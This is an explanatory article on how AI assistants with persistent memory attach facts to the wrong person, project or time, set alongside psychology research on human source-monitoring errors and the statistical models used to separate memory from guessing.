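# Misattribution errors in AI assistants that remember across conversations

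## What misattribution is and how an assistant's memory works

Many AI assistants keep information from one conversation and use it in later ones. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all do this in some form, and their makers call the feature memory. Misattribution is one way memory goes wrong. The assistant takes a fact that is correct for one person, project or time and presents it as belonging to another. The error is in the fact's binding, which is the link between a fact and the person, project or time it belongs to.

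Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, point out that the language model almost never changes when a user tells the assistant something. Instead, the application saves notes, loosely called "memory", and supplies them to the same model later. A binding error can therefore enter when software writes, rewrites or selects the notes, or when the model composes its answer.

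### Two people called Alex

A user works with two people called Alex. Alex Chen's standup (a short daily team meeting) has moved from 9:30 to 10:45, and the other Alex's is at 11:15. The user has mentioned all three times to the assistant over several weeks and now, while writing to Alex Chen, asks when Alex's standup is. This case extends an example that opens *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026), a study of memory failures.

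The same thing can happen with projects. Suppose the user runs two, Harbor and Orchard. Harbor's deadline has moved from May 4 to May 18, and Orchard's is June 1.

| Kind of answer | When is Alex's standup? (Alex Chen) | When is the Harbor deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10:45 | May 18 |
| Misattributed by person or project | 11:15 | June 1 |
| Misattributed by time | 9:30, given as current | May 4, given as current |
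| Fabricated | 2:00 | July 9 |
| Omitted | No time given | No date given |

A fabrication is an answer whose content appears nowhere in the stored history, such as 2:00, which nobody ever mentioned. The 11:15 answer is just as wrong for this user, but it came from the stored history, and someone who searches there will find it.

An omission leaves out something the store holds. In an abstention, the assistant declines to answer, or the system returns no memory, when nothing stored fits the request. Abstention looks the same as omission from the outside, but it is often the right behavior. If the user asks for Alex Chen's birthday, which has never come up, "I don't know" is correct, but the same reply about the standup is an omission because the store holds that information.

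The 9:30 answer is a stale value, meaning one that was once true of the right owner but has since been replaced. An assistant can keep a stale value and still use it correctly, as in "the standup was at 9:30 until it moved." The error is giving 9:30 as the current time. If the user never mentioned the move, that answer is merely outdated, because the system never had the information needed to place 9:30 in the past.

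Deng and Sinchaisri use "misattribution" more narrowly, only for facts about the wrong person, and count stale values separately. For a given request, they give every stored fact three yes-or-no labels. R is 1 if the fact states a value for the thing requested, for anyone whose name matches the request. I is 1 if the fact concerns the intended person. V is 1 if the value is still current. The 10:45 record has R = I = V = 1. The 9:30 record has R = I = 1 but V = 0, so it is stale. The 11:15 record has R = 1 and I = 0, so it is misattributed whatever the value of V. The 2:00 answer gets no labels because no stored fact contains it.

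Deng and Sinchaisri apply these labels to the memory block, the set of retrieved facts that the system puts in the model's prompt before it answers. Wrong-person exposure is the share of memory blocks that contain another person's value for the requested fact (about 12 percent for the main system in their controlled test). A block that holds both 10:45 and 11:15 counts as exposure even if the model chooses 10:45. The share therefore measures how often the wrong value reaches the model, not how often the user gets a wrong answer.

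Other researchers divide the errors differently. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) groups misattributed memories with over-generalized and privacy-sensitive ones as "memory misalignment". *TRUSTMEM* (2026), which is about merging memories, judges each update separately for omission, corruption and hallucination, but not for misattribution. A standup time that moved from one Alex to the other would presumably count as corruption, like any other altered fact. Error counts from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the categories match.

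### Source and owner

The source of a piece of information is whoever or whatever supplied it. Its owner is the person or project it is about. When people describe themselves, the source and owner are the same, so a memory system can ignore the difference for a long time without obvious trouble.

*SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a memory system for group chats, distinguishes the source of a statement from its owner. In "Alice believes that Bob has agreed", Alice is the source and Bob is the owner. A system that drops the source stores "Bob has agreed", which records Alice's guess as Bob's commitment. A system that confuses the source with the owner stores "Alice has agreed", which nobody claimed. To prevent both errors, each record includes the content and these fields: source, owner, scope (one person or the group), event, time, state, and a reference to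 the original message.

A source can also be a document. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's account of how Gemini uses personal data, gives the example of a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets in a user's mailbox. Gemini might conclude from the receipt that the user enjoys heavy metal, when the user bought the tickets as a birthday present for a brother. The receipt is reliable evidence of the purchase but poor evidence of who likes the music.

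### From conversation to answer

*MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a memory system into updating the memory, reading it and generating an answer. Dividing the work more finely makes it easier to see where a fact can become separated from the person it belongs to.

At the write step, the system extracts facts from a conversation, rewrites them and stores them. Suppose the user types "Alex moved our standup to 10:45" in a chat about Alex Chen. If the system saves "Alex's standup is at 10:45", the note no longer identifies which Alex. Similarly, a note that reads "the deadline is May 18" omits the project. Without a date, neither note shows when it was true. The system can also easily drop the source by shortening "Alice thinks the standup has moved" to "the standup has moved". Loomba and Leong give another example, in which a user with a gluten allergy asks for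 a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and a system that infers too readily concludes that the user is no longer allergic.

The write step also has to decide whether a new fact replaces an old one. Many systems do this with a key, a label for the slot that a value fills, such as "Alex Chen, standup time". When a new value arrives under the same key, the system retires the previous one. Deng and Sinchaisri describe two opposite ways for this to fail:

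- In a missed merge, the system gives 10:45 a different key from 9:30, and both times stay active.
- In a false merge, the system files the other Alex's 11:15 under Alex Chen's key, and 10:45 drops out of the active facts.

The false merge seems the worse of the two for the user, because the correct time is no longer in memory to be retrieved. The order of updates also matters. If the system applies them as they arrive, an old email that it processes late can restore the outdated time of 9:30.

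Consolidation is the merging or summarizing of stored facts into shorter records. It saves space, but it can easily combine facts about two people into one false record, as when two correct notes become "Alex has standups at 10:45 and 11:15." Zheng and colleagues warn that summaries, aggregated facts and generic memory graphs (networks of linked facts) may lose the source, owner, scope or version of a fact. Consolidation can also repair a binding. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 account of ChatGPT's new memory system, describes a background process that changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. That update is correct, provided the trip took place.

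Storage does not alter a record, but the record's fields limit what later steps can recover. If a note identifies the owner only in its wording, later steps have only that wording to rely on. Deng and Sinchaisri's records include the period during which the store treats a fact as active. They stress that this period describes the state of the store, and that an outdated value will stay active indefinitely if the system misses a revision. The link to the source can also disappear at this stage. In both ChatGPT and Claude, a saved memory can survive the deletion of the chat it came from, which leaves the user with no conversation to check it against.

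During retrieval, the assistant selects stored facts for the current request. A search for "Alex" and "standup" matches both people named Alex, and those two words don't indicate which one is meant. Many retrieval methods also return a fixed number of facts, even when the store doesn't contain the answer, so a request for Alex Chen's birthday may return the other Alex's.

Next, the system assembles the memory block. A record stored with a correct owner field may still reach the prompt as bare text, without its owner. Space is always short, so the system must select and condense. Venkatachary writes that a user's emails and photos often exceed Gemini's window of one million tokens (fragments of words) by orders of magnitude. Finally, the model writes its answer. It can pick the wrong time from a block that contains two, or confuse two people whom the block labels correctly. Users also cannot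 count on it to catch earlier mistakes. When Deng and Sinchaisri passed faulty blocks to two language models, errors from the prompt appeared in the generated text.

An error may surface long after the step that caused it. Deng and colleagues therefore look for the "earliest decisive faulty operation", the first faulty step whose correction would have made the answer correct if every later step had worked properly. If the write step dropped "Chen" in March and in May the assistant answers "11:15", the failure looks like bad retrieval, but the decisive fault is the write step in March.

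### How current assistants store and scope memory

Today's products combine three designs, and the details change often. What follows is the position in the makers' documentation as of late 2026.

The oldest design is a stored profile that the application adds to every chat. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of the risks of long-term memory, describes the usual arrangement, in which the application inserts text about the user into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. Claude's legacy memory, which only a small number of organizations still have, works this way. It produces a summary every 24 hours and adds it to each new chat outside a project. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves separate topics while the user chats. ChatGPT's older "saved memories",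 by contrast, are a list of individual items, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the improved version as a broader summary that the system keeps updating. Microsoft's Copilot automatically saves key information from chats, and Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* describes a similar Gemini setting that is on by default.

Profiles carry a particular risk of misattribution because they are documents about the user that also contain notes about other people. Anthropic, for example, lists "the people and places in your work and life" among the things Claude remembers. If a note no longer shows whom it is about, it will tend to read as a fact about the user.

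In the second design, the assistant searches past chats. On paid plans, Claude can search earlier conversations and add relevant passages to the current one, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Users can see each search, with links to the original chats. ChatGPT searches the history only when relevant context is likely to improve the answer. It may then list its sources below the response, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not show everything that influenced the answer. Gemini can draw on Gmail, Google Photos and other connected apps as well as past chats.

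Search has an advantage over a profile because the original message may still contain the surname and the date. But an old chat that mentions 9:30 matches the request just as well as the newer one that mentions 10:45.

The third design limits memory to a project. ChatGPT offers a project-only setting, and OpenAI says that chats under it can refer to other conversations in the same project but to none outside it. According to the August 2026 version of Anthropic's help article, each Claude project had a separate memory space. By late November, the default was looser. A chat inside a project now uses that project's memory and the user's general memory, but never another project's memory, and chats outside projects can draw on what Claude saved in projects. Users who want full separation must turn off a setting called "Use account memory".

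For the Harbor and Orchard deadlines, this means that an Orchard chat should not receive Harbor's date from Harbor's memory, while a general chat may receive both dates. The two Alexes are a harder problem because, if both work on Harbor, separating memory by project does not help the assistant tell them apart.

### A correct fact on the wrong occasion

Assistants also bring up correct facts where they don't belong, a mistake that resembles misattribution but has a different cause. For example, a user asks for help with a condolence note to Alex Chen, and the assistant adds a reminder about the 10:45 standup. The assistant has the right person and the current time, but the standup is irrelevant to the note.

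Pulipaka and colleagues use the term "cross-domain leakage" for cases in which a memory from one area of life influences an answer about another, where it is irrelevant. Google makes the same distinction in its list of known problems. When a user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around them, Google calls it overpersonalization. It lists the heavy metal tickets under a separate heading, for mistaking another person's preferences for the user's own. The two faults need different remedies, because better labels for people and dates will not teach an assistant when to leave out a true fact.

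Leakage can be common under test conditions. *PersistBench* found a median failure rate of 53 percent across 18 models on its cross-domain questions. This figure measures leakage, not misattribution, and it should not be read as a rate for everyday use because *PersistBench* searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail.

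## Experiments on how people confuse the sources of their memories

Psychologists studied misattribution in people for decades before software assistants began to keep memories. They usually call it a source-monitoring error, and they use "source" broadly. In *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, source memory means memory for where, when or how someone acquired a piece of information, so it covers the occasion as well as the speaker. Psychologists also count seeing something and imagining it as different sources.

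### How people infer a source

The source-monitoring framework is the standard account of how people confuse the sources of their memories. In *Source Monitoring*, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) used it to connect errors that psychologists had mostly studied separately, including mistaken eyewitness testimony, unintentional plagiarism and remembering fiction as fact. The framework's central claim is that people infer a memory's source when they remember it, rather than retrieving a stored label, and often do so too quickly to notice.

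People use several kinds of evidence to judge where a memory came from. *Monitoring what is real* lists sensory detail, time and place, meaning and emotion, and traces of the person's own thinking. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that it came from the radio. People also consider plausibility. In an example from *Source memory for advertisements*, a reader decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it matches the newspaper's politics. The reader can reach that conclusion without remembering the newspaper, and it will often be right, but it will be wrong when a newspaper prints something that doesn't match its politics.

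An earlier theory by Johnson and Raye (1981) addressed how people tell their own thoughts from things they perceived, a part of the problem they called reality monitoring. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory and contextual detail, while those of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. A person can weigh these features or compare the memory with earlier ones of known origin.

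Both methods rely on averages, so people can mistake an unusually vivid thought for an event. The evidence can also come from the wrong memory. Henkel and Franklin's *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects* reports three studies in which people more often claimed to have seen an imagined object when it resembled something they had seen. They made this mistake more often when the imagined object resembled a larger number of real ones.

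### The wrong speaker

In the "who said what" task, people watch a group discussion and then match each remark to a speaker. *Categorical and contextual bases of person memory and stereotyping* (Taylor, Fiske and colleagues, 1978) used the task to test whether people organize what they learn about others by race and sex. If they do, they should confuse speakers of the same race or sex more often than speakers who differ.

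In the first experiment, Taylor and colleagues played 21 white students a 15-minute recording of six men planning publicity for a play. A photograph of each man appeared as he spoke. Three photographs showed Black men and three showed white men, and each man made six suggestions. The researchers paired the photographs with the suggestions in two ways, to keep race separate from content. The students then had to assign all 36 suggestions to speakers, guessing where necessary.

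The students did badly, averaging 25.40 errors when guessing would have produced 30. In 12.36 of those errors, they chose another man of the same race as the actual speaker, and in about 13 they chose a man of the other race. Each suggestion had only two wrong speakers of the same race and three of the other, so Taylor and colleagues multiplied the cross-race errors by two thirds to make the counts comparable. This gave 8.67, significantly fewer than the 12.36 same-race errors.

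Random guessing would have produced about 12 same-race errors and 18 cross-race errors. The students made no fewer same-race errors than that, but they made about five fewer cross-race errors. This would be expected if they often remembered the speaker's race but not which man had spoken.

Half of the students knew in advance that they would have to match suggestions to speakers, and they showed the same pattern as the rest. Only one student reported deliberately using race as a memory aid. The white students did not confuse the Black speakers with one another more than they confused the white speakers with one another, which counts against unfamiliarity as the explanation.

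A second experiment, with 46 students and a discussion among three men and three women, found the same kind of confusion by sex. The students also attributed too many suggestions to one woman who stood out, crediting her with 4.83 on average, compared with between 3.89 and 4.57 for the other five speakers. According to Lumen Learning's *Social Categorization and Stereotyping*, later studies with this task found that people also categorize speakers by social role and by whether they are students or teachers.

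### The wrong combination

People can also join parts of two accurate memories into something that never happened. *Memory-conjunction errors* (Reinitz, Lammers and Cochran, 1992) gives the example of a man who meets a Mr. Gillcrest and a Mr. Rosemond and later calls one of them "Mr. Rosecrest."

In one experiment, 24 students studied 18 sentences such as "The lawyer saw the bear." After a 15-minute unrelated task, they wrote down as many sentences as they could and got 8.90 right on average. Thirteen students also produced at least one sentence that combined nouns from two different sentences, such as one in which the lawyer saw an animal from another sentence. Only three answers paired a studied noun with one that had not appeared. Misattribution was about six times as common as this kind of partial invention.

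Other experiments tested recognition. Students memorized two-syllable nonsense words or line drawings of faces and later said which test items they had studied. Some test items were recombinations, made from the syllables of two studied words or from the hair and mouth of one studied face and the eyes and nose of another. Others were half studied and half new. The table shows how often students said they had studied each kind of item.

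| Material | Studied | Recombined | Half new | Entirely new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words (48 students) | 93% | 33% | about 10% | not tested |
| Nonsense words, with a warning (24 students) | 84% | 19% | about 6% | not tested |
| Faces (24 students) | 87% | 46% | 23% | not tested |
| Faces, twice as many half-new items (30 students) | 82% | 57% | 20% | not tested |
| Faces, with entirely new items (48 students) | 71% | 52% | 19% | 13% |

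The warning explained that some words would combine familiar syllables in unfamiliar ways. It made students more cautious about every kind of word, including the ones they had studied, but they still accepted recombined words about three times as often as half-new ones. They were also fairly confident in their wrong answers. On a five-point scale where 4 meant "very confident," ratings for wrongly accepted recombined faces averaged 3.59 in one experiment and 4.19 in another.

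One objection is that the students may simply have responded to familiarity, since a recombined item contains twice as much familiar material as a half-new one. Reinitz and colleagues doubled the number of half-new faces in one experiment so that the old features appeared equally often in both kinds of item. Students still made more errors on the recombined faces, 34 against 24, although the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test. In the last experiment, students made barely more errors on half-new faces than on entirely new ones. If they had been responding to familiarity, errors should have risen steadily from new to half-new to recombined faces.

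That argument is not conclusive, because people might say yes only once familiarity passes some threshold. The sentence experiment is harder to explain by familiarity, since the students had to produce the sentences themselves and had no test items that could feel familiar.

### The wrong occasion

Research on repeated events has a legal background, because children who report long-term abuse may have to describe individual episodes that are often alike. In a typical experiment, children take part in several versions of an activity in which some details stay the same and others change. Later, they try to recall one of the versions. According to *The effects of episode similarity on children's reports of a repeated event* (2019), children become good at recognizing what usually happens but report the changing details less accurately.

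The children may remember those details well. Roberts, Wood and Wylie (2021), in *Children's ability to edit their memories when learning about the environment*, describe work by Brubacher and colleagues in which children could recall details from three of four versions but often placed them in the wrong one. A child might say that the puzzle came in the second session when it came in the third. By about age 7, children understand that the sessions were separate events, so the mistake does not come from treating the sessions as a single event.

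Researchers distinguish two kinds of wrong detail in memories of a repeated event. An internal intrusion comes from another occurrence of the event, and an external intrusion comes from none of them. Children who have been through an event several times make fewer external intrusions than children who experienced it once, but they make many internal ones because they have more true details to assign to the wrong occurrence. Repetition reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so a total error count would hide its effects.

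The outdated 9:30 standup time is only loosely comparable, because a new standup time replaces the old one, while a puzzle in the third session does not change what happened in the second.

### Someone else's idea

Brown and Murphy (1989) studied unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, in which people mistake another person's idea for their own. Participants in groups of four took turns naming sports, musical instruments, clothes and four-legged animals, until each had named four in each category. They then tried to write down only their own items.

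According to a Southern Methodist University blog, 75 percent of the participants claimed an item that someone else had offered. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) gives a much lower figure for the same research, 3 to 9 percent of cases. The first figure appears to be the share of people and the second the share of answers, which would make them compatible. For example, someone who gives 16 answers, each with an independent 9 percent chance of being another person's, has a 78 percent chance of making at least one such error.

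How often people unintentionally plagiarize depends heavily on the task. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in four puzzles, then tried to recall the words they had found and to find new ones. They plagiarized substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had.

Earlier studies found that people who improve someone else's idea are much more likely to claim it later as their own than people who imagine it or hear it again. One explanation, based on the framework, is that improving an idea leaves traces of mental work, which people treat as a sign that the idea was theirs. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark tested the alternative that people claim improved ideas because the ideas have become personally relevant. They had some participants improve ideas for their own use and others improve them for an older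 adult, and concluded that personal relevance was not the reason.

*Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* found that people remembered actions they had watched as their own, and their own actions as ones they had watched. The similarity between memories of doing and watching can explain both errors in a way that vanity cannot. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of research, concluded that source monitoring was the most plausible explanation for inadvertent plagiarism.

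### What makes the errors more likely

Similarity between sources has the broadest support as an explanation for these errors. People confused speakers of the same race in Taylor's experiment, children confused repeated sessions, and people mistook imagined objects for real ones when the two looked alike. *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* tested similarity directly for plagiarism. It found that perceptual similarity, distraction and the setting in which people tried to remember all affected how readily they took others' responses for their own.

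Distraction while learning harms source memory more than recognition of the fact itself. A person who half listens in a meeting may later recognize a deadline but not remember whose project it belongs to. Delay has a similar effect, because information about the source may fade or become impossible to retrieve while the fact remains. In the puzzle experiments, both the length of the delay and how thoroughly people had processed the words affected how often they plagiarized.

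Remembering more facts does not necessarily make people better at remembering their sources. Roberts and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which children who remembered more about two similar events were also more likely to confuse them. In another study they describe, a child and an adult made a collage together. The children who learned most were also the most confused about who had placed which piece, and they claimed some of the adult's pieces as their own. Blending sources may even help children build general knowledge, for which it often doesn't matter who supplied each fact.

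### Whether expectations change memory or only guesses

People also make errors that fit their expectations, and psychologists disagree about how this happens. Suppose someone reads that a toothbrush was in the kitchen and later says it was in the bathroom. The expectation may have distorted the memory, or the person may have forgotten the room and guessed a likely one.

Simple accuracy scores cannot separate memory from guessing. If people remember the room for half of the objects and guess the expected room 80 percent of the time for the rest, they will be right about 90 percent of the objects in expected rooms and 60 percent of those in unexpected rooms, even though they remember both kinds equally well. Researchers therefore use statistical models to estimate memory and guessing separately.

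Using such a model, Bayen and colleagues found that expectations seemed to change how people guess a source but not how well they remember it. *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* (Nieznański, Obidziński and Ford, 2023) summarizes that work and the two kinds of guess it identified. Some guesses follow general knowledge, such as where toothbrushes belong, and others follow proportions that people noticed during the experiment. For example, if most of one speaker's remarks were about money, people will tend to attribute to that speaker any remark about money whose source they have forgotten.

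Other experiments suggest that expectations do affect memory, but in the opposite direction. Mieth, Schaper and colleagues (2020), in *Memory and metamemory for social interactions*, review studies in which people remembered an item's source better when it was surprising, such as a bathroom for a frying pan. People were also especially good at remembering that a partner with a trustworthy-looking face had cheated them.

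Mieth and colleagues asked participants to predict their own memory, both for household objects and for partners in a game played for real money. On average, participants predicted that they would remember unsurprising pairings better than surprising ones, the reverse of the established finding. Asking for predictions also improved source memory for the unsurprising pairings but not for the surprising ones.

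Nieznański and colleagues tested whether people recollect a common combination of features better than a rare one simply because it appears more often. In their first experiment, people studied 81 words in two colors and two sizes. Four fifths of the large words were in one color, while the small words were evenly divided between the two. Two of the three experiments favored the view that such proportions don't affect memory. The third favored the view that they do, but only when the proportions were extreme and the researchers had made the features easier to bind together.

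On balance, guessing is the better-supported explanation for why people assign facts to the source they would expect. People remember surprising pairings better, which works against such errors, and the one result that found better memory for common pairings depended on special conditions. But all of these estimates rest on the models' assumptions. The experiments also used brief lists in laboratories, so they don't show how years of knowing someone might affect memories of what that person said.

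### What changes when a system can store labels

Unlike human memory as the source-monitoring framework describes it, an assistant's memory can explicitly store whom a fact is about. Software can store "Alex Chen" next to a 10:45 standup, and the label won't fade over time. If the label is correct and reaches the prompt, the model doesn't have to infer whose standup it is. Human error rates therefore can't predict an assistant's. Delay and distraction also have no direct counterpart in stored text, although a longer history will usually contain more facts that resemble one another.

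The comparison with human memory is more useful when a stored note doesn't record who said it. A model that sees only "Alex's standup is at 11:15" has to infer the speaker from context and plausibility, much like a student who remembers a suggestion but not who made it. If models err as people did in the human studies, they would more often confuse people in the same team or role, and would tend to attribute an unusual fact to the person it seems most typical of. Researchers would have to test both predictions on language models, which may use quite different cues. They would also have to test separately whether a model can tell its own earlier text from what a user wrote.

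Some of these methods can be used to test AI assistants, whatever mechanism causes their errors. Taylor and colleagues allowed for the number of available speakers, and the same kind of correction applies to assistants. Suppose an assistant attributes the other Alex's details to Alex Chen five times, and details from nine other colleagues to Alex Chen 15 times in all. Most of the errors involve people with different names, but the other Alex accounts for five and each of the nine colleagues for fewer than two on average. Tests can also include facts absent from the assistant's memory store, much as Reinitz and colleagues used half-new items. This can show whether the assistant misplaces real information or accepts anything that sounds right.

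Source labels also depend on what happens when the information first arrives. *Binding an Event to Its Source at Encoding Improves Children's source monitoring* (2017) points out that people infer sources at retrieval but can only use what they encoded. An adult can help by explicitly linking an event to its source, for instance by reminding a child that wearing the cape belonged to "the time that I was the doctor." An assistant could similarly link information to its source when it saves a memory.

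People don't always act on a warning about a source, even when it is clear. Roberts and colleagues had 54 children aged 7 to 12 study two websites about the environment and tested them a week later. Before the test, the researchers told some of the children that one site contained errors and not to use anything from it. The 10- to 12-year-olds left out what they had learned there, but the 7- to 9-year-olds still used it. The younger children may have forgotten which site each fact came from, or they may have known and failed to apply the warning. With an assistant, an investigator can check the stored record and the prompt for the source label.

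## How to tell a wrongly attached fact from an invented one

A wrong answer alone is not enough to show how it arose. An assistant that gives 11:15 as Alex Chen's standup time may have used the other Alex's record, or it may have had no relevant record and invented a plausible time that happened to match the other Alex's. Psychologists use statistical models to separate memory from guessing, and these models also help with assistants, although an assistant's answers need their own scoring scheme.

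### Separating memory from guessing

In a source-monitoring test, people study items from two sources and later see them again among new ones. For each item they answer "source A", "source B" or "new". *TreeBUGS* (Heck, Arnold and Arnold, 2017) uses data from an experiment in which 84 people learned statements from a doctor and a lawyer. Someone who correctly answers "doctor" may remember that the doctor made the statement, or may only recognize the statement and guess who made it.

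Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder (1996) devised the two-high-threshold multinomial model to estimate how often each of these happens. "Multinomial" refers to the several possible answers. The thresholds are points that memory either reaches or misses, and a person whose memory misses one may have to guess.

| Parameter | Probability that a person... |
|---|---|
| D | recognizes an item as one they studied |
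| d | remembers the source of an item they recognize |
| a | guesses source A for a recognized item whose source they have forgotten |
| b | guesses that an item they don't recognize was one they studied |
| g | guesses source A after guessing that they studied the item |

Suppose that a statement came from the doctor, who is source A. A participant can reach the answer "A" in three ways:

- The participant recognizes the statement and remembers the doctor, with probability Dd.
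- The participant recognizes the statement, forgets who made it and guesses the doctor, with probability D(1 − d)a.
- The participant doesn't recognize the statement, guesses that it is an old one and then guesses the doctor, with probability (1 − D)bg.

Only one of these can happen on a given trial, so the probabilities add up:

P("A") = Dd + D(1 − d)a + (1 − D)bg

The answer "B" requires a wrong guess about the source, with or without recognition:

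P("B") = D(1 − d)(1 − a) + (1 − D)b(1 − g)

The participant otherwise answers "new", with probability (1 − D)(1 − b).

Two participants both recognize 80 percent of the items (D = 0.8) and guess "old" for a fifth of the rest (b = 0.2). The first remembers the source of half the items she recognizes and otherwise guesses evenly, so d = 0.5 and a = g = 0.5. For items from A, her probability of answering "A" is 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.62. The second never remembers a source but guesses A three times out of four, so d = 0 and a = g = 0.75. His probability is 0 + 0.60 + 0.03 = 0.63.

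| Item and answer | Remembers half the sources | Remembers no sources |
|---|---|---|
| From A, answers "A" | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| From A, answers "B" | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| From B, answers "A" | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| From B, answers "B" | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| From either, answers "new" | 0.16 | 0.16 |

On items from A, the participant with no source memory does slightly better. Items from B expose him, because he keeps answering "A".

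When people remember both sources equally well, source memory can be calculated by subtraction. The formula for answering "A" to an item from B lacks only the first term, Dd, of the formula for an item from A, so the difference between the two rates is Dd. This is 0.62 − 0.22 = 0.40 for the first participant and zero for the second. D can be calculated similarly using new items. If people detect new items as reliably as old ones, they answer "new" to 96 percent of new items and 16 percent of old ones, so D is 0.80. For the first participant, d is therefore 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5.

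These shortcuts depend on treating several parameters as equal. The full model has eight parameters, because recognition can differ among items from A, items from B and new items, and source memory can differ between A and B. The experiment yields three answer rates for each of the three kinds of item, but each set of three must add up to 1, so only six rates are free to vary. Many combinations of eight parameters would fit those six rates equally well, so researchers have to set some parameters equal on theoretical grounds. *Refining Bayesian hierarchical MPT modeling* describes the simplest version, which has four parameters, and Mieth and colleagues used a version with a single source-guessing parameter for their kitchen and bathroom items.

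According to *The contribution of semantic control to elaborative episodic encoding*, measuring guessing from the new items and adjusting the other answers in proportion still mixes up memory and guessing, because the correction depends on how well people recognize the items. The new items also yield little data. At the rates above, people would wrongly assign a source to only 4 percent of them, or about one of the 32 new items in Mieth and colleagues' test.

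The threshold model treats memory as all-or-nothing, while in signal detection theory the evidence for each source varies by degree. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* compared the two approaches in five experiments that manipulated response bias and concluded that they were "at least equally valid as measurement tools". Researchers can thus use the threshold model to separate memory from bias without settling how memory works.

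To adapt this test for an assistant, a tester can replace the two sources with two people and ask whose standup is at 10:45, whose is at 11:15 and whose is at a time nobody mentioned. An assistant that credits everything to the most frequently mentioned person will do well in a test about that person alone, just as the second participant did. But the equal-memory assumption is harder to defend here, because the assistant's memory may hold dozens of notes about Alex Chen and only one about the other Alex.

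Pooling answers is also risky. Heck and colleagues warn that combining data from people who differ can bias estimates and make confidence intervals too narrow or too wide. For example, an average confusion rate isn't meaningful for an assistant that always confuses the two Alexes and never confuses Priya with Tom.

### Imprecise answers, swaps and guesses

The multinomial model suits questions with a few fixed answers. Other memory experiments use a continuous scale. People might see several colored dots, then a marker at one dot's location, and choose that dot's color on a wheel. Bays, Catalao and Husain (2009) divided the errors in such tasks into three kinds:

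- An imprecise answer falls near the right color.
- A swap falls near the color of another dot.
- A guess can fall anywhere on the wheel.

*mixtur*, a paper on software for analyzing these tasks, gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

p(answer) = (1 − u − n) × φ(answer − target) + u/2π + n × [average over the other items of φ(answer − item)]

Here u is the probability of a guess and n is the probability of a swap. The function φ is a bell-shaped curve wrapped around the wheel, and its width shows how precise memory is. A guess is equally likely to land anywhere on the wheel, which measures 2π radians, so its probability density is 1/2π. The formula gives swaps the same precision as correct answers. A computer then searches for the values of u, n and the width that best fit all the answers.

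The flat term matters because some guesses land near another dot's color by chance. If an investigator counts every answer within 15 degrees of another dot's color as a swap, each of the other dots covers 30 of the wheel's 360 degrees. With two other dots, about 17 percent of pure guesses would count as swaps if the colors are far apart.

The estimate also depends on what researchers assume about the largest errors. In *There Is no Theory-Free Measure of “Swaps” in Visual Working Memory Experiments*, Williams, Robinson and Brady (2022) fitted two models to the same simulated errors. The Bays model estimated a swap rate of 9 percent and a newer model estimated 20 percent, though both fitted the data well. The Bays model treats answers far from every item as guesses, whereas the newer one treats many of them as very imprecise memories, including memories of the wrong item. The two models agree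 only when memory is strong. A third method, which makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed, could produce negative swap rates when memories of different items influenced one another.

Standup times can raise the same problem. If Alex Chen's standup is at 10:45 and the other Alex's is at 11:15, an answer of 11:00 could be an imprecise version of either time, a blend of the two, or an invention. Testers can avoid this by using values without in-between answers, such as locker numbers.

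### Whether apparent swaps are guesses

A person who has forgotten the target may deliberately report another item they remember. The answer is then a guess, even though its content comes from memory. Psychologists disagree about how many swaps arise this way.

Tabi, Husain and Manohar (2026), in *Evidence from multifeature whole-report in visual short-term memory*, point out that the usual task asks about only one feature of one item. If someone reports the blue dot's color for the red dot, the researcher doesn't know what that person would have reported for the blue one. Tabi and colleagues showed people three dots and asked for the color and location of all three. In some trials participants got one feature as a cue, and in others they had to report both.

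In the uncued trials, the estimated swap rates were about 3 percent when the dots had appeared together and 6 to 7 percent when they had appeared one after another. Only about half of these swaps were true exchanges, in which two dots traded colors. In the rest, a color moved to the wrong dot, and one or both features of the other dot in the pair were classed as guesses. With cues, the estimated swap rates were 15 and 17 percent. Tabi and colleagues argue that cues inflate the estimate, because a person who has forgotten which location goes with which color can still report a real color, and the analysis counts it as a swap. They also cite work by Pratte, in which low-confidence swaps were spread evenly over the other items, as guesses would be, while confident swaps tended to involve the item closest to the cue.

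The opposing evidence comes from *Swap errors in visual working memory are fully explained by cue-feature variability* (McMaster, Tomić and colleagues, 2022). In the first experiment, ten people memorized the locations and orientations of six ellipses, then saw an orientation and had to give the matching location. They made more swaps, giving another ellipse's location, when the ellipses were rounder and their orientations harder to remember. McMaster and colleagues also measured how precisely people remembered the orientations when asked for them directly. A simulation based only on that measurement, with no adjustable parameters, accurately predicted how often swaps would occur. This suggests that people usually reported the wrong item because they misjudged which one the cue meant, while the link between each item's location and orientation stayed intact.

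The prediction is strong evidence against strategic guessing, at least for this task. But participants always had a cue and reported one feature, so the experiment could not show what happened to the other items. Tabi and colleagues consider the guessing question unresolved, and *Alpha phase coding supports feature binding during working memory maintenance*, also from 2026, describes the origin of swaps as still debated.

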